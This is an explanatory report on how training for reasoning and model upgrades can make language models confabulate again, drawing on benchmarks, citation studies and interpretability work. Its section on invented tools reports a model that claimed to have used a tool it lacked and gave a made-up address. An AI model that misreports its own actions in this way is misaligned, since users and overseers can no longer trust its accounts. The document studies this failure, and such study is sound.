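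The reasoning model did worse in all six pairs, and in some it did much worse. But four of the six reasoning models are "distilled", meaning their developer trained them to imitate reasoning written by R1, without reinforcement learning of their own. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of outcome reward itself. The HaluEval scores are also strange, because picking between the two answers at random would score about 50%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. Ignorance alone would not produce a score that low. Unfinished or badly formatted replies may partly explain it, and Li and Ng list incomplete output among the causes of error. The decline also isn't universal, since o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

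Li and Ng manually classified R1's errors on 200 random HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common cause was a false step in the reasoning, and the second most common was a final answer that contradicted sound reasoning. In some cases R1 had already written enough to reach the right answer but kept reasoning and ended up with the wrong one. The large number of false steps is what one would expect if outcome reward doesn't penalize them. But because the sample included only questions that R1 had failed, it shows how R1 goes wrong, not whether its reasoning does more harm than good overall.

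None of these tests reports abstentions separately. Other evidence on abstention is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer SimpleQA questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggests that they may have used their reasoning to recognise when they did not know the answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini, which had an abstention rate of 52%, is also a reasoning model, so reasoning models can abstain often.

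*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions after standard reinforcement learning for reasoning. An invented example of such a question is how far a train travelled, given only its departure and arrival times. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, most of the models' refusal rates were below 10%, and some were near 1%.

These results suggest that the loss of abstention depends on what the training rewards. A model trained only on answerable questions has no chance to learn when to abstain.

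### The dispute over complete and partial training

Reasoning models commonly go through two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, such as long worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it then practices on questions with checkable answers. Hu and colleagues report that studies disagree about how this training affects confabulation. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the full sequence reduces it, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after supervised fine-tuning.

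Li and Ng's scores give each side some support. R1 went through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, yet it scored below V3 on all three tests, which counts against Yao and colleagues. The distilled models had only supervised fine-tuning, and in the two pairs above they lost 18 to 30 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 8 for R1. Yao and colleagues would predict this larger loss, but the distilled models are also much smaller than R1, which may explain part of the gap.

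The second stage, reinforcement learning, might help. Hu and colleagues cite work in which supervised fine-tuning harmed performance on questions unlike the training examples, and later reinforcement learning partly repaired the damage. The repair remained incomplete when the fine-tuning had fitted its examples too closely. But this work concerned performance in general, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would restore a lost abstention.

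The two sides may also be measuring different things, since a single rate does not show whether a model knows more or abstains more. A better test would be to train copies of one base model with each stage alone and with both, then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions. Outcome reward gives no credit for abstaining, so the choice of training questions would probably matter more than the number of stages.

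### Rewards for abstaining

The simplest remedy is to include training questions that the model should refuse to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* tests this on four models, varying the share of unanswerable mathematics problems in the training questions from 0% to 50%. With a 10% share, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a separate set of human-written unanswerable problems rose from 1% to 81%. The training problems were synthetic, so the model had not simply memorised the test. Refusals also increased on other kinds of questions, and accuracy on answerable problems generally fell only modestly.

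This shows that a developer can restore abstention with little effort, at least in small models. It is less certain that this would help the lawyer, because a careful reader can see that an unanswerable mathematics problem lacks a necessary quantity, whereas the lawyer's request looks like any other legal question. To abstain, the model has to recognise that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

A penalty for wrong answers addresses that case more directly, because abstaining then scores better than guessing on questions the model usually gets wrong. The right size for the penalty is hard to choose, partly because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift. A high penalty could also backfire early in training, when the model still gets most questions wrong. It might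 then learn to abstain on nearly everything and stop making the attempts that could help it improve.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer with each question, so that one model can guess freely in a quiz and abstain readily when errors have serious consequences. They tested this as a way of evaluating finished models, not as a training method.

### Rewards for true steps

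Li and Ng designed a reward that also depends on whether the reasoning is factual. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into sentences, and a separate model compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is the score for the final answer plus the average score of the sentences.

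FSPO also adjusts the advantage of individual sentences. If an attempt has a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get a negative advantage of the same size. Training can thus discourage a false step even when the final answer is right. Likewise, supported sentences in an unsuccessful attempt get a positive advantage.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train three small models on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved on all three factual tests, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HaluQA. It also rose from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Any reinforcement learning would have produced some of this improvement, but FSPO also outperformed ordinary GRPO with the same model and questions, both on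 HaluEval and on a harder mathematics test. Using more than 2,000 factual questions brought no further gain on HaluEval.

The method needs reliable evidence for every factual training question, and Li and Ng did not try it on models larger than 8 billion parameters because of the cost. It also may not penalize invented citations. No Wikipedia passage mentions the invented case *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, so none contradicts it. A sentence that merely names the case would probably score 0, the same as a harmless connecting phrase, and its tokens would keep the advantage of the whole attempt. If the final answer was right, training could make the invented name more probable. To prevent this, the reward would have to treat a citation as false until the checker had found the case.

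## How more knowledge and longer reasoning can lead to the old false answer

A fixed confabulation can return even when the developer penalises wrong answers. A new model that knows somewhat more than the old one may answer a question the old one declined to answer, and still get it wrong.

### Crossing the answer threshold

Suppose each wrong answer loses one point, which makes the answer threshold 50%. On a set of 100 questions, the old model has a 40% chance of getting each one right, so it abstains on all of them and gives no false answers. An upgrade raises that chance to 60%, so the new model answers all 100 and gets about 60 right and 40 wrong.

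No fault in the new model explains the return of the old false answers. The model knows more, and it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Its score on the 100 questions has risen from 0 to 20 points.

The same gain in knowledge removes false answers on questions that the old model already answered. To see both effects together, imagine three groups of 100 questions, on which the old model's chances of being right are 20%, 40% and 60%. Each upgrade raises the chance in every group by 20 percentage points, up to 100%.

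| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong in the middle group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 | 200 | 0 |
| First upgrade | 140 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Second upgrade | 240 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Third upgrade | 280 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises at every step, but false answers become more common before they become rarer.

So better knowledge alone can bring false answers back to questions where a model had been abstaining. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether they would be the same false answers as before, because that depends on whether the model's errors on a question concentrate on one answer, which a shared naming habit might cause. The example also assumes that the model accurately judges its chances of being right, which the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties did not do.

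In the lawyer's case, version C may have learned many real court decisions on transport, so that it names a real and relevant one in 60% of requests for such decisions. If no court has ever ordered a full refund for late delivery, the lawyer's request belongs to the other 40%, but version C still names a decision, as it does for the other requests.

### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

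A language model can answer without literally comparing a probability with a threshold. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of what happens inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and shows which ones strengthen or weaken others.

The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default, because one group of features is active whenever someone asks a question and pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information. A well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" features that inhibit this default, and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features,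 the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same failure sometimes happens without any intervention. When the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity features can still suppress the default, and the model then makes up something plausible.

Anthropic observed this in one model, using a method that it acknowledges captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Applying the finding to upgrades is an extrapolation. A later model has usually been trained on more text, so it presumably recognises more names, including some that appear too rarely for it to learn anything about them. For those names, the upgrade would make the model less likely to abstain but would not supply the facts needed to answer. But Anthropic did not compare successive versions, and better post-training could also make a model less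 likely to treat a familiar name as a known subject.

If enough articles cite the invented court case *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* and version C trains on them, the model might recognise the name. When a colleague asks what the court decided, it could then give a confident summary, even though the case appears in its training data only as a citation.

Models have many facts that they can't readily retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, with two wordings in each of two directions. For example, one direction asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other asks which band played its first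 gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking (written-out reasoning) they could not recall 25% to 33%. Larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily recall them better. A larger model could therefore have more subjects whose names it recognises but whose facts it can't produce. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, so the share of stored facts must be much lower for obscure court decisions.

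### From a fragment to a confident citation

A reasoning model can turn such partial knowledge into a false answer step by step. Version C might handle the lawyer's request as follows.

1. It recalls a fragment. Courts have ruled on late delivery, and the names of such cases often pair a surname with a shipping company. Both statements are true.
2. It fills the gap by inference. A leading case on full refunds would probably have a name like *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, which is still the most probable name of this kind under version C's weights.
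3. It treats the inference as a fact. Version C builds on the name just as it would on a correctly recalled one. The next sentences discuss what the court in *Tarrow* held, and add a year.
4. It gives a final answer that is more confident than its support. The word "probably" has gone. The reasoning has added detail but no evidence, and the lawyer may see only the citation.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* describes an example from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model was asked in what year AAAI, a society for AI research, had honoured someone. With little reasoning, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. When it reasoned for longer, it wrote "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a list of fellows that it could not consult, wrote that it was "fairly sure", and wrongly answered 2005.

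One example can't show how common this is. The same work also measured where the eventual wrong answer first appeared in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. At high effort, then, more of the reasoning follows the guess, and the wrong answer often recurs in that part. The model doesn't necessarily guess sooner, because high-effort reasoning is much longer, so a guess made after the same number of words would also come at a lower percentage.

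A model's final answer is more often wrong when its reasoning contains false facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each question 100 times with thinking on. They extracted the facts the model stated in its reasoning and checked each one with a separate search-enabled call to the same model. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the answer was correct in 41.4% of attempts with only correct intermediate facts and in 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

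Hard questions could produce both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, which could account for much of that gap. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, plotting the success rate with false intermediate facts against the rate without them. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, so a smaller gap remained. This is still a correlation, because they did not insert false facts into otherwise sound reasoning to test their effect.

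### Invented tools

The clearest evidence that training models to reason makes them invent more comes from tests with tools, which are functions that a model can call to look something up or carry out an action. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) chose 296 tools and wrote requests that a model could fulfil only by using the right one, which they then withheld. In one task the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing.

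When asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, classified responses as hallucinations or not. The table gives the percentage of responses classified as hallucinations before and after each change.

| Model | Change | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
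|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on tool use, without reasoning | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same, with reasoning before each call | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distillation from R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Distillation from R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| DeepSeek | V3 → R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | Ordinary → thinking version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |
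| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

The rate rose in every row. It also rose when Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school mathematics, so practice with tools is not the whole explanation.

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because the two training runs used the same data, reward and settings. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, accounts for the increase. However, the model also learned far more in the run with reasoning, where its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with only 0.28 in the other run. Perhaps a model that had learned to use tools equally well without reasoning would have invented tools as often.

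Some of the other increases are small. For Qwen3-8B with no tools, turning thinking on raised the number of hallucinations from about 12 to 16 in 296 requests, which could easily be chance. The measure also covers more than invention, because the judge counted any use of the irrelevant tool and any direct answer to the request as a hallucination.

A developer might not notice such a change before release. After the training with reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a standard test of calling tools rose from 13.6 to 23.5. When the trained model was told not to use any tool it had not been given, its hallucination rate in the no-tool task fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses reduced the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the training task dropped from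 0.45 to 0.34.

These results apply to the lawyer's question only by analogy, because a model can tell from its prompt which tools it has but not which court decisions exist. A model trained to call tools may also have a tendency to act that has no equivalent in answering questions.

### Knowing the facts and still answering wrongly

A model may also give a false answer that its own knowledge contradicts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question names both scientists, gives a description that fits either, and then adds a fact that rules one out. The researchers separately asked each model about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether it knew enough to choose correctly. They ran each model without search, with less and more thinking. For DeepSeek, this meant using its separate chat and reasoning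 models.

| Model | Errors, less thinking | Errors, more thinking | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 61% → 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 55% → 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 58% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.50% | 3.15% | 78% → 80% |

More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates are not comparable with the others'. In most settings, more than half of the errors were on questions where the model had answered both factual checks correctly.

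The proposed explanation is that a strong association from pretraining can outweigh a condition in the question. For instance, a model asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" might pick Einstein, because his name and the theory's so often appeared together in its training data. The association must be specific, such as one between a person and a prize. A general preference for famous people would not explain the results, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they did not confirm that frequency was the cause.

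If this explanation is right, correcting a model's knowledge may not be enough to remove a confabulation. Version C could have learned that carriers rarely owe a full refund and still produce *Tarrow*, because it so strongly associates a request for a case on full refunds with a name of that form. This goes beyond what the experiment tested. Its models chose between two real people and could not abstain, and the researchers explicitly say that the experiment does not cover answers a model invents because it lacks knowledge.

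When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. But models can still make errors when the prompt contains the deciding information. In a second test, they answered 500 everyday questions such as "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.

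### Thinking time and factual recall

Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning can help even with simple factual questions. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. Thinking increased the chance that a single answer was right, and often led to an even larger increase in the chance that at least one of many answers was right. The models could therefore give some correct answers that they would almost never have produced without thinking.

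Part of the benefit came from extra computation, regardless of the reasoning's content. With its reasoning replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 26.2% on the cleaned-up SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. The benefit was smaller when the filler was very long.

The rest came from recalling related facts. With thinking off, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the answer. Just as a recalled fragment can lead to a false citation, a related fact makes the right answer more probable if the fact is true and the answer is stored. Keeping only the attempts that stated facts and got them all right would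 have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's expected accuracy on the cleaned-up SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%.

Calderon and colleagues report that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. In a few cases, thinking also led the model to a correct answer when it did not seem to have stored the fact. They warn that relying on such inference may promote hallucination, since it can include educated guessing.

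Neither group set out to measure what happens to abstentions, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* did. It compared models with thinking off and on, and the results varied greatly between models. The table shows percentages of SimpleQA questions, with abstentions calculated from the two published rates. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means their minimal setting.

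| Model, thinking off → on | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |

Thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its false answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles the threshold example instead: it abstained half as often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Qwen3-8B learned nothing useful from thinking but abstained far more. (The prompts for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not invite the model to abstain, because with such an invitation both abstained on more than 80% of questions.)

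Once a model was already reasoning, having it reason for longer helped much less. Most of the 14 models showed no consistent gain in accuracy. On SimpleQA, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort raised the share of false answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

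Some of those lost abstentions may have come from reasoning that stopped early, rather than from any recognition that the answer was unknown. When asked for the amount of a bail bond, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "I don't know" with a budget of 256 thinking tokens and gave a confident wrong figure with 512. At the lower budget, its reasoning had stopped before it reached an amount. A developer who limited thinking to save money could accidentally fix a confabulation, and an upgrade with a larger budget would undo the fix.

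### When reasoning catches the error

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to notice that it has no support for an answer. Version C might propose *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, fail to recall the court or a judge, and abstain. It might also question whether any court has ordered such a refund.

Some models become more cautious with more thinking. Grok-3 mini's share of false answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points from low to high reasoning effort, and 93.1% of the false answers that disappeared became abstentions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B showed a similar pattern and a larger fall. These questions all had real answers, so the added abstentions reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than detection of a false premise. The evidence on false premises is little more than Tay's test, in which ChatGPT with thinking sometimes recognised that a reference was fake.

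Reasoning helps more reliably when the model can check a source. On 200 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, increasing the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini with a search tool raised its share of correct answers from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

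*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* attributes the difference to the information limit mentioned earlier. More computation helps if a model has not fully used the relevant information in its weights or search results. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the model becomes more likely to answer or more likely to abstain. This fits most of the findings above. Thinking helped models recall Wikipedia facts they had stored, and it helped Claude and DeepSeek choose between scientists when they mostly knew the deciding facts. The large increases in false answers came on obscure questions without search, where the model could abstain but did so less often as it reasoned longer.

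Studies that turn on a model's thinking tend to report better recall, but those that extend existing thinking mostly find little gain. An upgrade can turn thinking on, extend it, or raise the default effort without the user noticing. A longer answer may also contain more claims that could be false.

The lawyer's request is the unfavourable kind if version C has to answer from memory. If version C had access to a database of court decisions, it could use the same extra reasoning to look up *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* and find no such case.

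## What successive model releases show about confabulation

The mechanisms described so far explain how an upgrade could bring a false answer back, but not how often this happens in released models. Several groups have put the same questions to successive releases, and their results conflict.

### Eight free versions of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people representing themselves in court were likely to use it.

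Liu and colleagues wrote the prompts by taking real court filings that contained invented citations and working out what request could have produced each one. In one prompt, they requested an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation on court fees, listed facts about the plaintiff's finances, and asked for relevant supporting cases. The models wrote over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

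| Default model in free ChatGPT | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release (mid-2024) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% |

The rate of hallucinated citations fell by about 95%, then rose to more than five times its lowest value. If the eight models wrote equal numbers of citations, about 1,000 each, the best GPT-4o release hallucinated about 12 and GPT-5.1 about 66. Liu and colleagues tested the difference by bootstrapping (drawing many random samples from the results to see how much the rates vary by chance) and obtained a p-value of 0.001. The comparison probably overstates the rise slightly, because the lowest of several measured rates is likely to be low partly by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

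GPT-5.1 confabulated far less than GPT-3.5 but more than GPT-4o, so whether users saw an improvement when they upgraded to it depended on which version they had been using.

One possible reason is that the newer models put more citations in each document and drew them from a wider range of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it named had been cited over 500 times. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. Models should invent more when they go beyond famous cases, just as they get more birthdays wrong than capitals. But the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and included the release with the lowest confabulation rate, so obscurity alone can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

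The count leaves out real cases that a model cites for points they do not support, so the true share of bad citations must be higher. It also includes some real cases cited with the wrong page number, which are closer to slips than to inventions.

Liu and colleagues report rates but don't track individual invented cases across models. Each of the original filings contained at least one known invented citation, so they could have searched for those case names in the output of all eight models. Without that check, we can't tell whether GPT-5.1's invented cases are all new or include some that GPT-3.5 gave two years earlier.

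Liu and colleagues conclude in a summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that free and low-cost models are probably not improving on legal citations. They base this on one company's free models up to late 2025. Newer and more expensive models look much better.

### Fifty old findings on newer models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) asked how long published claims about language models stay true. They chose 50 widely cited findings and repeated the tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other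 models still did.

For each finding, Queen and Zou plotted the strength of the effect against the models' release dates, fitted a trend line, and read off the line's value at the end of September 2026. They divided this value by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a finding "expired" if this ratio is 0.2 or less.

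| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Two of the findings that no longer hold are that models invent citations and that they tend to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The findings that models invent package names and give false answers on niche subjects have only weakened, which fits Churilov's results. One of the three findings that have strengthened is that models' praise follows the user's preferences.

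The analysis has not yet been peer-reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature. In the same article, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautions that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. Such references can increase even while new models invent fewer of them, because a better model does not help people who keep using its predecessor.

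The results are good news about confabulation in general, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the best current models as at or near zero on invented citations. They are less informative about upgrades, because a trend line smooths out the kind of reversal Liu and colleagues observed. If we applied Queen and Zou's scale to the ChatGPT series, with GPT-3.5's rate of 25% as the original effect, the best GPT-4o release would score 0.05 and GPT-5.1 would score 0.26. A line through the whole series would still slope downwards, despite the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1.

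The line also combines models that nobody would upgrade between. Users move from one version of a product to the next, but the 20 models come from different companies and range from small to very large. Queen and Zou say that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. The threshold also allows many errors. If the effect for invented citations is the share of citations that are fake, the finding would count as expired at a fitted rate of 11%, which is a fifth of 55%.

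A falling rate is also weak evidence about any one question. Suppose version A invents a case on 25 of 100 legal questions, version B on 5, and version C on 3. C's three false answers may still be to questions that B handled correctly, and they may repeat the case names that A invented. Researchers can measure this turnover, called item churn, only by comparing versions question by question.

### Invented laws from memory

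The lowest rates come from *NitiBench+* (2026), in which models must cite the relevant sections of Thai statutes, rather than court decisions as in *Who Checks the Citations?*. In one setting the models have no search tool, so every citation comes from memory. The researchers checked each citation against a collection of Thai laws and counted it as hallucinated if the law was not in the collection or had no section with that number. They excluded citations they could not check against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations.

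| Model, from memory | Invented sections |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% |

The first two rows show successive versions of one model, and the number of invented citations rises from none to one. This increase is almost certainly not worth worrying about. If Fable 5.1 had the same underlying rate as Fable 5.2, it would still have had nearly a 30% chance of inventing none of its 6,157 citations.

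Additional post-training on law removed only about a quarter of the citations that GLM 5.3 Flash invented. The resulting model, GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, still has an invented-citation rate of 11.1%, far above those of the best general models.

Statutes are probably easier to cite without inventing them than court decisions are. A country has a limited number of laws, and a plausible section number in a long law usually exists even if it is the wrong one, so the test would count it as a real citation. Most of the invented citations were to laws that do not exist. The rate of invented citations is a share of the citations a model gives, so a model can keep it low by citing only laws it is likely to get right. That may be the best behaviour for a lawyer's purposes, but the rate doesn't show how much the model left out.

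### Longer conversations on difficult subjects

Models do much worse on *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each starts with a written question, and a second model, playing the user, asks two more. The researchers check each claim in the answers and count it as hallucinated if the source it cites does not exist or does not support it.

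The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives average rates for two families of models without search.

| Model, without search | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% |

Only the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking is an upgrade in the usual sense, and it lowered the rate by 18 percentage points. The other comparisons within each family are mainly between models of different sizes, and the larger models do better.

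Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from about 60% to about 30%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. In these results, whether a model has search matters about as much as which model it is. An upgrade that makes a product search less often could therefore undo the gain from a better model. *NitiBench+* supports this, because how often its models invented citations depended on whether they used the search tool they were given.

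Search removes some kinds of error better than others. On the research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of nonexistent references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims not supported by their source fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the two rates were 6.4% and 51.6%. In the lawyer's case, an upgrade that adds search might replace *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* with a real decision that has nothing to do with refunds. A check for the old name would then pass even though the advice was still bad.

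Reasoning generally lowered the confabulation rate, although DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate further. Models that reasoned more wrote longer and more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong. The rate per claim can therefore fall while the number of false claims rises. If a model gets 6 of 10 claims wrong and its successor gets 10 of 20 wrong, the rate falls from 60% to 50%, but the reader has four more false claims to find.

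*HalluHard* also tracks individual false references, but only within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in its later ones, probably because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply and builds on its own mistakes. These are not recurrences in the sense used here, because no upgrade is involved, but a recurrence could happen in the same way. If the lawyer reopens an old conversation after the upgrade, version C reads version A's answer as part of its prompt and may repeat *Tarrow*, even if it would never have produced the name in a new conversation. Anyone testing whether a confabulation has come back should therefore start from an empty conversation.

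In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about things the researchers had invented. They gave false answers far more often about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers or works in local galleries. The Decoder reports that the researchers attribute this to fragments of such information in the training data, which are enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one. Anthropic observed something similar with names that a model recognises but knows nothing else about. A test that includes only nonexistent things could therefore give a developer too favourable a view of a new version.

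### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In the best-known case of newer models confabulating more, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in 2025. Both set records in coding and mathematics. But on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% and o4-mini 48%, according to TechSpot, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini had rates of 16% and 14.8%.

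OpenAI's technical documentation said that "more research is needed" to explain the increase. Neil Chowdhury of the research organisation Transluce, a former OpenAI employee, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for these models might amplify problems that the usual post-training had reduced but not fully removed. This is close to the suppression described earlier. If he is right, a later stage of training can undo a fix made in an earlier one.

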